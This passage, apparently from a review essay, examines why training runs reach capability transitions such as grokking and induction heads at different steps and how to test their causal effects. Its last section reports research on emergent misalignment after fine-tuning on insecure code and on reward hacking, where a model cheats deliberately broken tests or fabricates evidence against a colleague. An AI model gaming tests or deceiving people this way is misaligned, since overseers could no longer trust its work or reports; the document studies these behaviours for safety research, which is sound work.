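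In the other model, the classes fill two balls in several dimensions, and the classifier is a plane between them. The weight along the line joining the balls settles quickly, and the others settle slowly. With many training examples, some initial weights lead to generalization during the fast stage, after a delay that varies from run to run. The remaining runs all generalize during the slow stage and share a single delay, so the distribution of delays has two peaks. Žunkovič and Ilievski also simulated the learning of a cellular automaton, a simple rule for updating a row of cells, and usually found two peaks. Stronger weight decay shortens the delay in the model but often lengthened it in the simulations.

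Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, treat grokking as the moment when the weights have shrunk far enough. Let V be the sum of the squared weights, which falls exponentially after memorization. Grokking comes when V drops from V_mem, its value at memorization, to a threshold V*:

delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and κ is a measured correction for the training algorithm. In their main setting, V falls from about 11,900 to 2,500, κ is about 0.25, η is 0.001 and λ is 1, so the delay is roughly 3,100 steps. They add that the weights must also turn about 47 degrees from their direction at memorization. On 26 runs in other settings, whose delays varied 41-fold, the formula was off by 17.7% on average. Runs in the same setting differ by about 20%, so the formula predicts how the settings affect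 the delay but does little to identify the late seeds.

The correction κ varied by about 14% between runs in the same setting. A run with a low κ shrinks all its weights slowly, which could delay everything it learns. But Truong and colleagues estimated κ from the waiting period, and the shrinkage slows as the weights near their final size. A long wait can therefore cause a low estimate of κ as well as result from a low κ.

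| Account | Spread of onsets | What makes a run late |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a barrier | Exponential, CV of 100% | Chance, until the last moment |
| Leaving a saddle | Fixed in steps, so the CV is smaller when the wait is longer | A small initial displacement or weak early noise |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Long tail of late runs | The initial strength of one operation |
| Žunkovič and Ilievski, points on a line | Long tail, ending in runs that never change | The sample of training examples |
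| Žunkovič and Ilievski, two balls | Two peaks | The initial weights |
| Truong and colleagues | Narrow, if runs shrink at similar rates | Large weights at memorization or slow shrinkage |

### Thirty forecasts of induction

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) provides the best evidence on how early a run's lateness can be seen. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds on an artificial language in which passages repeat at varying distances. Onset was the point at which a model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats (about a sevenfold increase in the probability of the correct token) at two consecutive tests. Onsets ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400, a 1.31-fold spread, which suggests a coefficient of variation of about 7%.

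Howe tried to forecast each onset from when a previous-token head formed. This attention head passes information from each token to the one after it, and an induction head needs that information to find what followed an earlier token. Howe counted the head as formed when its score for attending to the preceding token first reached 0.10. The seeds formed this head in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977, 95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). In all 30 runs, the head formed before induction appeared, by 825 to 1,125 steps (median 975).

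A threshold on the training loss ranked the seeds equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, because the loss was already falling as induction appeared. The models' slight early improvement at predicting repeated text was almost uncorrelated with timing (−0.03).

Another 15 runs could not acquire induction. Ten trained on the same language without the repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None triggered a false forecast. In a different language, where knowing the previous token helps prediction by itself, all ten runs that were blocked from acquiring induction still formed the previous-token head. So the head is not sufficient for induction, and a forecast has to combine it with early signs of the behaviour. The combined rule gave no false alarms and ranked ten new seeds perfectly.

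Howe also fixed the original rule in advance and tested it on new runs. The rule predicted a 300-step window for each onset. The onset fell inside that window in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model with sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language. This is careful work, but it covers one ability in very small models on artificial text. Howe is the sole author and registered the predictions in Howe's own public code repository rather than with a third party.

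Most of the variation in onset between seeds existed before the previous-token head formed. Chance in the last 1,000 steps added little, which is evidence against barrier crossing in these models. The experiment doesn't show how much earlier the seeds diverged, or whether the initial weights or the data order caused the divergence.

### A constant fraction or a constant lag

The fixed lead of about 975 steps did not hold when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs from all the experiments, Howe found that the precursor appeared at a roughly constant fraction of the time to onset. The median was 0.843, with half the runs between 0.825 and 0.865, although onset times varied threefold. Howe then predicted that onset would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's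 step, and all five runs at a new learning rate fell within that range.

We would expect a constant fraction if each run had its own speed. Suppose that run i completes s_i effective steps for every actual step, and that the precursor needs 5,500 effective steps and induction 6,500. A run at 90% of normal speed (s_i = 0.9) would reach them at steps 6,111 and 7,222. The precursor's lead would grow from 1,000 to 1,111 steps, but the ratio between the two times would stay the same.

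However, much of the variation among the 80 runs came from deliberate changes to the training settings. A lower learning rate slows both events, but a seed that is late at a fixed learning rate may not be slow in the same way. Howe's published figures for the 30 seeds fit either a lead proportional to the time to onset or a constant lead. If the lead were always 15.7% of the time to onset, it would range from about 890 steps in the earliest run to 1,160 in the latest. The observed range of 825 to 1,125 is slightly wider, and a constant lead of 975 steps with some scatter would also produce it.

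Data from the individual runs could probably distinguish a constant lag from a constant fraction. If onset is regressed on the precursor's step, the slope should be 1 for a constant lag and about 1.19 for a constant fraction. Based on the published ranges, 30 seeds would give a standard error of roughly 0.04 on the slope. Howe has released the data, so this check needs no new training.

Even a slope of 1.19 would describe only one chain of events, in which a previous-token head leads to an induction head. A seed might be slow along this chain and on time in everything else. The evidence is mixed but leans against a single speed for the whole run. If fast seeds were ahead in everything, their early improvement on repeated text should also have come sooner. Howe's correlation of −0.03 is no evidence of that, although the early improvement is small and may be too noisy to rank runs.

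Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to compute 16 output bits, each from its own set of three input bits. The networks learned the bits one at a time, in abrupt jumps, and different seeds learned them in different orders. If the seeds differed only in speed, they would all learn the bits in the same order. But these 16 subtasks are equally hard, so chance has more influence on their order than it would on the order of language skills that differ in difficulty.

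*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) compares when two models learned 5,955 test examples of varying difficulty. Both models learned them in a similar overall order, with more local scatter among the examples learned late. The models were trained on different mixtures of data, which can change the overall pace of learning. The result therefore suggests that skills of unequal difficulty keep a rough order even when the pace changes, but it doesn't show how much seeds differ in speed.

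In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, a late run is slow only in learning to look back through the list. Until it learns this, it memorizes labels at a rate that doesn't depend on its progress towards that skill. After that, memorization slows sharply because little error remains to correct. A run that changes late should therefore have memorized more than an early run at the same step, and that difference would be a real effect of the transition.

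### The bias from a slow run

Suppose an unwanted behaviour increases by 1 percentage point per 1,000 effective steps, and the transition has no effect on it. Each training step counts as one effective step in normal seeds and 0.9 in slow seeds. If the transition takes 9,500 effective steps, it happens at step 9,500 in normal seeds and step 10,556 in slow seeds. At step 10,000, only the normal seeds have gone through the transition, and the behaviour has increased by 10 points in them and 9 in the slow seeds. Someone comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute the 1-point difference to the transition, and adding more seeds would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

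For a behaviour that drifts by d points per 1,000 effective steps, the bias at step t is

d × (s_early − s_late) × t / 1,000.

Subtracting a baseline at step t₀ replaces t with t − t₀. In the example, the gap is already 0.9 points at step 9,000, so using that step as the baseline reduces the bias from 1 point to 0.1. A recent baseline therefore corrects well for slow, steady drift, but less well if the drift accelerates. It can't help with effects that take many thousands of steps to appear, because measuring those requires a long interval.

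If onsets differ because the runs progress at different speeds, a wider gap between onsets makes the problem worse. Runs A and B change at steps 6,000 and 9,000, so B would have to progress at two-thirds of A's speed. Steady drift would then raise the unwanted behaviour 1.5 times as fast in A as in B. The earlier example of non-parallel trends had these same rates, and only 2 of its estimated 8 points were due to the transition.

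Differences in run speed can also make two onsets look linked when they are not. If the transition needs E effective steps and the behaviour needs F, run i reaches them at E/s_i and F/s_i, so the behaviour's onset is F/E times the transition's. Plotting one onset against the other then gives a slope of F/E, whereas a fixed lag gives a slope of 1. Behaviour P in the earlier table appeared at step 10,000 on average and the transition at step 8,000, so run speed alone would give a slope of 1.25. The measured slope was 0.96, with a standard error of about 0.05, which fits a fixed lag much better. If P had followed the transition by only 200 steps, the predicted slopes would have been 1.025 and 1, and six seeds would have been too few to distinguish them.

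### Progress before onset

A run may also be a poor control because it has already begun to change. Barak and colleagues called this hidden progress in a 2022 paper, which Sahasrabudhe cites for the observation that progress builds up long before outward measures change. Nanda and colleagues studied it inside a transformer that groks modular addition. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* says their 2023 paper divides training into memorization, formation of the circuit that does the arithmetic, and clean-up. Much of this change happens before test accuracy jumps.

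This violates the assumption that the transition has no effect before onset, if the behaviour under study responds to the partly built mechanism. The previous-token head could well have effects of its own. In Howe's second language, it formed even in runs that could never acquire induction, because it improved their predictions. Any behaviour that depends on pairs of neighbouring words might shift when the head forms.

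How much this matters depends on how early the precursor appears. If it appeared at 0.843 of the time to onset, it would be present from about step 5,060 in run A and about step 7,590 in run B. Step 5,000 would then narrowly qualify as a clean baseline, and run B at step 7,500 would narrowly qualify as a clean control. In Sahasrabudhe's task, the network's output began to depend on the selector about halfway through the wait. With a precursor that early, run A would start to change around step 3,000 and run B around step 4,500. By step 7,500, run B would have been changing for 3,000 steps, and the only clean comparison would be between steps 3,000 and 4,500.

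Precursors can also spoil a baseline in public models. Howe examined five sets of Pythia checkpoints and found that at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) the previous-token score was 0.37, nearly four times the threshold in the 30-seed experiment, while the induction score was only 0.019. Step 512 is the last checkpoint before the gap in which induction heads form. A researcher who used it as the "before" measurement would miss any effect of the previous-token head.

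If the precursor is known, dating each run by it instead of by the visible onset solves this. The estimate then covers the whole process, including whatever the precursor does by itself. But an unknown precursor may come even earlier, and a flat loss curve does not rule that out. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) trained models to work out a rule from examples in their input. During the plateau, the models' outputs closely matched the best answer that ignores those examples, so they had already learned something while the loss was flat.

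### Checking the controls

Medical researchers sometimes test a method on a placebo outcome, one that the treatment could not have affected. A study of induction heads could use knowledge of which words are common, or a grammar rule that requires no copying. If runs that acquire induction early are also ahead on these skills at the same training step, a likely reason is that those runs learn faster in general. Howe does not report such a test.

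Baherwani and colleagues have data for a rough test of whether seeds that are early on one skill are early on others. They dated several skills in ten Pythia seeds at each of five sizes, including repetition, pattern completion and indirect object identification (working out who receives something in a sentence with two names). All these skills rely on attention to particular earlier tokens, though, so they may share parts of the model, and a correlation would not prove that the whole run is fast. Finding no correlation would be more informative, but a real one could go undetected with ten seeds, because it would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.36 with 30 seeds.

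The usual comparison of early and late runs before onset can also include the loss, the size of the weights and any known precursor. This comparison has low statistical power, and the gaps caused by differences in speed start small. In the example with slow seeds at 90% of normal speed, the gap is 0.2 points at step 2,000 and 1 point at step 10,000. Runs can also match on everything measured and still differ elsewhere. For example, the MultiBERTs runs had near-identical losses but different weights.

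Researchers can also plot each run's curve against t/τ, the fraction of its time to onset that has passed, instead of t. If the curves before onset line up better this way, the runs probably differ in speed. Only the part before onset is useful, because a behaviour that the transition triggers will line up at onset on either scale. Curves that are nearly flat before onset will line up on both scales, so this check would miss a difference in speed that affects the behaviour only later.

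Rescaling by τ can reveal the problem but can't fix it, because every run then changes at exactly 1 and none can serve as a not-yet-changed control for another. The design needs some runs to change later than their speed predicts. If speed were the only reason for differences in onset, seed timing would provide no natural experiment. A researcher could estimate each run's speed from several placebo skills, compare runs after equal numbers of effective steps, and use whatever variation in onset remains. However, the runs would then no longer match in tokens processed or learning rate, since both depend on actual steps.

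Finally, using separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order can show why some runs are late. Training every combination of six sets of initial weights and five data orders takes 30 runs, as many as Howe's experiment. If runs with the same initial weights change at nearly the same step whatever their data order, the initial weights decide the onset, as Nguyen and Reddy's formula implies. If their onsets still vary widely, a researcher can compare early and late runs with identical initial weights, which removes one source of confounding.

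Such a comparison would still miss confounding from the data order. An order that puts many useful examples early might bring forward both the transition and the unwanted behaviour. Comparing each run with others that used the same order would reveal this, but only if the order has a similar effect on every set of initial weights. The onset may instead depend on the pairing of weights and data order, or on rounding, which changed whether some of Ootani's runs grokked at all. Repeating a few of the 30 combinations on different hardware would show how much of the variation comes from neither seed.

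## Experiments that move the transition on purpose

Researchers have to work out what else differs between the early and late runs, whether they compare ordinary seeds or move the transition deliberately. If they move it, they know why the timing differs, but the intervention may have changed other things too. BERT's grammar heads are the best case for comparing the two approaches, because Chen and colleagues tried both.

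### A correlation that did not appear

Chen and colleagues use the term syntactic attention structure for the pattern in which particular attention heads link grammatically related words. To measure it, they pick the best head for each type of grammatical relation and count how often its strongest attention falls on the right word. They measure grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to "These patients do respect himself", so guessing scores 50%.

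Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, the strength of the structure did not correlate significantly with BLiMP accuracy or with the loss. The size of the correlations is unclear, because the paper reports R² values of −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for the loss, and a squared correlation can't be negative. These figures must measure something else, perhaps the error of a badly scaled prediction. With 25 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and a true correlation of 0.3 would be missed about 70% of the time.

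The comparison also used each model's final level of the structure, not the step at which it appeared. When Chen and colleagues encouraged the structure in another experiment, grammatical ability rose sharply before the structure had finished rising. They suggest that the structure only has to pass some threshold, in which case differences above it might not matter.

Comparing onsets would have tested whether runs that form the structure early also improve at grammar early. Twenty of the 25 models have no intermediate checkpoints, so they can't be used for that test. The missing correlation is therefore a reason for caution when comparing finished models, but it gives almost no evidence about whether seed timing would work.

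### A penalty on syntactic attention

For the experiment, Chen and colleagues trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

Here L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss for filling in masked words, and the sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from one word to the other in any head, summed over both directions. A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and higher scores are better on both GLUE and BLiMP.

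| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure penalized until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Under the constant penalty, neither the structure nor grammatical ability showed its usual sudden rise. The models still learned some grammar, since 67% is well above guessing. Chen and colleagues accept that a model can eventually find other ways to represent part of it.

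The penalty also raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.02, so it may have made the models worse at everything. The rewarded models make this less likely, because they scored as well as ordinary models on the BLiMP grammar test despite a much higher loss of 2.39. However, the reward and the penalty may damage models in different ways, and with three seeds per condition, the BLiMP scores for ordinary and penalized training have a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

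The experiment doesn't contradict the missing correlation, because only the experiment included models without the structure.

### Lifting the penalty

A penalty that lasts throughout training tests whether the structure matters. To test timing, Chen and colleagues penalized the structure with λ = 0.001 and then set λ to zero at a chosen step. A brief penalty made the structure appear earlier and rise more steeply, although common sense suggests it would cause a delay. A longer penalty delayed and weakened the rise, and a still longer one prevented it, even though the models were free to learn the structure once the penalty ended.

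Their explanation is that the structure competes with another strategy. Under the constant penalty, the loss curve bent at about step 6,000, well before the structure normally appears, and then fell much more slowly than in ordinary training. Around the bend, the models began to get better at using words from a long stretch of surrounding text, relying less on grammatical links. A short penalty seems to give them useful features from this strategy, which then help the structure to form. After a long penalty, the strategy is entrenched. The worst time to lift the penalty was around step 6,000, in the middle of the change.

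Chen and colleagues first compared the models after the same total amount of training, so models released later from the penalty had trained for less time without it, which could explain their weaker results. They therefore measured every model again exactly 50,000 steps after its release and found broadly the same pattern.

The learning rate is harder to rule out. It rose for the first 10,000 steps, so a model released at step 6,000 started learning the structure at about twice the learning rate of one released at step 3,000. That difference might have contributed to the bad results at step 6,000, along with the timing of the competing strategy.

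The most useful finding for causal inference is that grammatical ability consistently took off after the structure did, even when Chen and colleagues changed the structure's onset. In ordinary runs, both might simply follow the amount of training, but training duration alone would be a less likely explanation for the ability moving when the structure does. A researcher could make this precise by plotting the two onsets against each other across release times and checking for a slope near 1. Chen and colleagues concede that the penalty might act on something closely tied to the structure instead of the structure itself.

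### A shortcut to induction

Olsson and colleagues moved the onset of induction by changing the network's design. For each token, an attention head computes a key, a vector that helps determine how much attention the token receives. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of token j with the key of the token before it:

new key = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own mixing weight s, which lies between 0 and 1. A head can then find the token that followed an earlier "cat" without a previous-token head in a lower layer. With this change, one-layer models, which normally never form induction heads, developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

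Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads were only one of several causes of in-context learning, some of the improvement would come early and the rest at the usual time. They report that the improvement instead moved together with the heads. They rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms may contribute.

However, smeared keys also give the network a new capacity throughout training, which makes any skill that depends on pairs of neighbouring words easier to learn. Some of Howe's models, for instance, formed previous-token heads even though they could not acquire induction. If an unwanted behaviour appeared earlier in smeared-key models, the cause might be this easier access to the previous token rather than induction.

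### Induction from a donor

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) made induction appear earlier by transplanting weights. They trained a donor model with 127 million weights on up to 100 million words, kept the body of the network, and replaced everything tied to the donor's vocabulary. They then trained this model and a randomly initialized baseline on new English text, with three seeds per configuration. They measured success by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

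With an English donor, the transplanted model formed induction heads early, and its perplexity fell to about 30% below the baseline's. This advantage peaked while only the transplanted model had the heads. It shrank as the baseline formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words, and was about 4% after 100 million. In runs of 300 million words, the final difference was 0.8%, within the noise between seeds.

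The comparison of runs A and B relies on such a gap, which opens when one model changes and narrows when the other catches up. Someone who compared the 300-million-word runs only at the end would miss the gap and conclude that early induction makes no difference. But differences in perplexity may be unusually short-lived, because induction directly improves prediction and the baseline soon learns it too. A bias that a model picks up between the two onsets might last longer.

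A transplanted body may carry much more than induction heads, and it has also trained for longer than the baseline. Fittschen and colleagues found that German and Turkish donors helped almost as much as English ones. After 10 million words, the best German and Turkish donors lowered perplexity by 35% and 37%, compared with 45% for the best English donor, so most of the early benefit did not come from knowledge of English. But donors trained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matched brackets, formed no induction heads and still gave an advantage of about 15% early on, so transplanted weights can evidently help for reasons other than induction heads. They can also do harm. Donors trained on only a million words made perplexity 24% to 51% worse after 10 and 30 million words of further training.

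To isolate the heads, Fittschen and colleagues moved selected parts of the English donor into random networks, trained them for 30 million words, and calculated how much of the full donor's gain each network achieved. They also replaced the same parts of the donor with random weights and kept the rest.

| Parts | Gain when added to a random network | Gain left when removed from the donor |
|---|---|---|
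| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and all six of these heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The six identified heads did far better than six random ones, but transplanting the previous-token heads alone produced most of the gain. These heads may have helped the network form its own induction heads sooner, or they may have improved its predictions directly. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole circuit, including its precursor.

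Fittschen and colleagues then built the circuit by hand in a random network, using statistics measured on the donor without copying its weights. Before training, the network's induction heads put 74% to 81% of their attention on the correct earlier token, compared with about 0.6% in a random network. After 30 million words, the median perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 with the full donor and 88.4 from random weights.

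Of these interventions, this one best separates the effect of a transition from the effect of training duration. The hand-built model and the baseline are trained on the same amount of text under the same learning-rate schedule, and the hand-built circuit contains no knowledge of any language. But the circuit fixes where the heads are located, and it supplies previous-token heads as well as induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues tested it after only one amount of training and measured only perplexity. A natural next step would be to test other behaviours in the same models at several points before and after the baseline forms its own heads.

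### Branching from one checkpoint

Researchers can also remove differences between runs by saving a checkpoint before onset and continuing training separately from copies of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes these branched runs as a basic tool for studying how mechanisms form. Two branches have the same initial weights and the same training history up to the split, so they share whatever made that seed fast or slow until then.

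The copies need to include the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients, so two networks with identical weights will take different next steps if their averages differ.

Branches need something to make them diverge, but it can be tiny. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes an experiment with pairs of image networks, in which one network in each pair had a single weight changed by 0.1% at the start. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. The change had less effect than a new seed in short training runs (7.0–7.5% disagreement against about 8.5%), and less effect when made later in training.

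Language models can diverge even faster. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At various checkpoints, they copied the model, perturbed the copy's weights, and trained both versions on the same batches. A perturbation of size 0.00001 at step 2,000 changed 35.7% of the model's top predictions within 200 steps but barely changed the loss. A thousand steps after branching, the two versions disagreed on about 27% of predictions if they had branched at step 2,000, but on only 1% to 1.5% if they had branched at step 4,000.

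Much of this difference may come from the learning rate. Across ten checkpoints of one run, how far apart the branches' updates ended up had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate, but only 0.64 with the sensitivity score Liu and colleagues designed for this purpose. Branches that split while the learning rate is high will tend to end up farther apart than those that split later.

An early split gives the onsets more time to spread apart by chance, but the branches also have more time to diverge in other ways, which can bias the comparison just as differences between seeds do. A late split keeps the branches similar but may leave their onsets almost the same. In Howe's experiment, onsets ranged over 1,750 steps across 30 seeds, but once the previous-token head had formed, the remaining wait varied by only 300 steps. Branches that split at that point would probably have onsets within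 a few hundred steps of each other.

Changing the order of the remaining text would make the branches differ more, but they would again have read different text, which branching was partly meant to avoid. When Liu and colleagues changed the order, the branches' losses differed by about 0.5 nats, compared with at most 0.06 nats after a small change to the weights or the optimizer's memory. Nobody has yet measured how much branches from one checkpoint differ in their transition onsets, as opposed to their predictions.

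### A random nudge

The two approaches combine well. Branching removes the differences between seeds, and a small intervention opens a gap in timing that chance alone might not. Assigning the intervention at random also provides what the seeds could not, an instrument that a researcher controls. (The seed can't serve as one because it affects the outcome by many routes besides the onset.) An experiment could go as follows:

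1. Train 20 seeds to step 5,000, before any of them changes, and save the full state of each.
2. Make two copies of each seed and toss a coin to decide which copy gets the nudge, for example a small reward for a certain kind of attention that lasts 200 steps.
3. Remove the nudge and continue both copies on the same batches with the same learning rate.
4. At step 7,500, record whether each copy has changed and how often it shows the unwanted behaviour.

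The copies start out identical, so the coin toss mainly guards against accidental differences in how they run afterwards, such as one copy always running on a different machine.

Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the average rates of the behaviour in the nudged and ordinary copies, and D₁ and D₀ the shares that have changed. The standard instrumental-variable estimate of the transition's effect is

(Y₁ − Y₀) / (D₁ − D₀).

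Suppose that 16 of the 20 nudged copies have changed but only 6 of the 20 ordinary ones, and that the behaviour occurs in 27% of tests in the nudged copies and 23% in the ordinary ones. The nudge raised the rate by 4 points and the share of changed runs by 0.5, so the estimated effect of the change is 4 / 0.5 = 8 points. This estimate applies to the 10 seeds that changed only because of the nudge. Fast and slow seeds appear equally in both groups, so run speed can't produce this result. It could if we compared the 6 changed ordinary copies with the 14 unchanged ones.

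The calculation assumes that the nudge affects the behaviour only by determining whether a run has changed by step 7,500. This is wrong if the effect grows after onset, because the nudge can then also make a difference in the 6 seeds where both copies have changed. If the nudged copies in these seeds changed 1,000 steps earlier, and the behaviour rises by 4 points per thousand steps after onset, these seeds contribute 6/20 × 4 = 1.2 points of the 4-point average difference. The remaining 2.8 points come from the 10 seeds where only the nudged copy has changed, so the effect in those seeds is 2.8 / 0.5 = 5.6 points instead of 8.

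The remedy is to use steps since onset as the treatment, counting zero for unchanged runs. An effect of 5.6 points corresponds to 1,400 steps. The average nudged copy therefore has (10 × 1,400 + 6 × 1,000) / 20 = 1,000 more steps since onset than its twin. Dividing 4 points by 1,000 steps recovers the rise of 4 points per thousand steps. If the effect were less regular, the result would be an average slope.

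Pairs of copies also improve the slope test. Across ordinary seeds, the onsets of the transition and the behaviour can rise together because some runs are slow. Within a pair, the nudge changes the transition's onset while the seed stays the same. If the nudge moves the transition from step 9,000 to step 8,000, a behaviour that follows the transition should also appear 1,000 steps earlier, while one that depends on training duration should appear at the same step as before.

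The nudge must also push every run in the same direction. If it brought the transition forward in some seeds and delayed it in others, the effects in the two groups would partly cancel, and the estimate could even have the wrong sign. This is a practical concern because Chen and colleagues found that a short penalty and a long one had opposite effects on the onset. A pilot study with a few seeds would have to establish the direction first.

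### Does a short penalty pass the test?

The exclusion restriction is the hardest condition to meet. It requires that the nudge affect the outcome only by changing when the transition happens. Chen and colleagues' penalty until step 3,000 is a good test case because it is brief, it moves the onset, and the models train normally afterwards. To use it as an instrument for grammatical ability, we would have to assume that those 3,000 steps affect later grammar only by changing when the syntactic structure appears.

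The penalty probably fails as an instrument for the effect of timing on grammatical ability, because it changed more than the transition's timing. It made the structure's rise larger as well as earlier. It also favoured the competing strategy, which uses more of the surrounding text and could directly help or hurt grammar. After longer training, the briefly penalized models' predictions still differed more from those of ordinary models than ordinary seeds' predictions differed from each other. The changed timing might have caused that difference, but so might the early use of the competing strategy.

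Even a small failure matters because the formula magnifies it. If the nudge itself raises the behaviour by 1 point and changes the status of half the seeds, the estimate is off by 2 points. If it changes the status of only one seed in ten, the estimate is off by 10 points. A gentler nudge is likely to have fewer side effects, but it also changes the status of fewer seeds, so it isn't necessarily safer.

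Changing the learning rate would be the easiest intervention but among the worst, because it alters how fast the model learns everything. Adding repeated passages to the training text might make induction appear earlier, but it also changes what the model is trained on. Briefly rewarding attention to the previous token leaves the text and the learning rate unchanged. However, as with smeared keys, previous-token attention may affect the behaviour being studied without induction.

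A researcher can look for such side effects before trusting the estimate. One check is to compare the two copies after the nudge ends but before either starts the transition. Any gap in the behaviour then must come from the nudge or from a precursor that it brought forward. Another check is to apply the same nudge to a model that can't go through the transition, such as a one-layer model, which can't form ordinary induction heads. If the unwanted behaviour rises there too, the nudge affects it directly. One-layer models may react differently from deeper ones, so finding no rise would be reassuring but not conclusive.

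Using two nudges with different side effects would give a further check. If a reward for previous-token attention and a few extra repeated passages both make induction appear earlier, each gives a separate estimate of the transition's effect. Side effects could not easily explain close agreement between the estimates unless both nudges shared them. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one nudge is probably affecting the behaviour other than through the transition, or the two are shifting the transition in different sets of runs.

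## Testing whether misalignment follows a jump in capability

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. In 2022, Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that AI systems will at some point begin to do well in fields far outside their training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that their alignment will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The argument relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led to more descendants. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to avoid it. Soares expects something similar in AI because systems learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different training tasks, while nothing comparable makes their goals match those of their developers.

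Critics mainly reply with the reverse claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes's review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents both cases and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. Early comments on Soares's post criticize its analogy between AI training and evolution. One commenter argues that the two are similar only in some ways, and that any successful alignment method will exploit one of the differences.

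A single training run can't show whether a new skill causes misbehaviour that follows it, because the misbehaviour could also come from longer training on a flawed reward, or from an earlier internal change that produced both. Comparing runs that differ only in seed and acquire the skill at different steps could help, but no published study appears to have used seed timing for this. The closest experiments track misalignment during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data.

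### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment.

Two papers from the same year describe the onset of misalignment as a transition. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp change within a narrow window of fine-tuning steps. Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed after the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, had peaked. Dating the onset by that peak would therefore place it too early.

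The transition has been hard to reproduce. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, following Turner and colleagues' method. The small set of weights they were training changed direction abruptly near step 200, but this did not match the changes in misalignment. When they switched to sound advice, the model seemed to recover after only 40 examples, but much of this apparent recovery came from the sound answers being longer. They do not report how many seeds they used. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, mostly saw misalignment increase steadily as the training loss fell, so there may be no sudden onset whose timing could be measured.

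Even where the change is sudden, it is a change in misalignment, not in capability. To test Soares's claim, a researcher also needs to know when a skill emerges in the same runs.

### Learning the task first

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) come closer in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* because they measured a skill and misalignment together. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds for nearly all of them, and trained matching models on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned if the two versions differed by a statistically significant amount in how they completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only two models became misaligned with both seeds. The table shows the last checkpoint (out of 40 steps) before misalignment appeared, and how well the model had learned to write insecure code by then.

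| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has nearly mastered the task. Within one run, though, the total amount of training could equally be responsible. The two Qwen seeds are weak evidence against mastery as the trigger, since the one that became misaligned earlier had learned less of the task. But two seeds are far too few to rely on, and both onsets depend on a significance test. With more completions per checkpoint, the test would detect smaller differences and date the same onset earlier. One Llama-3.1-70B seed counts as misaligned, while the other narrowly missed the cut-off (p = 0.051).

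A further experiment shows that a model can learn the task without most of the misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance but showed 76.5% less misalignment.

### Learning to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward through a loophole. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. They also measured misalignment in unrelated situations, including one where the model acts as a trading assistant and can fabricate evidence against a human colleague to gain influence.

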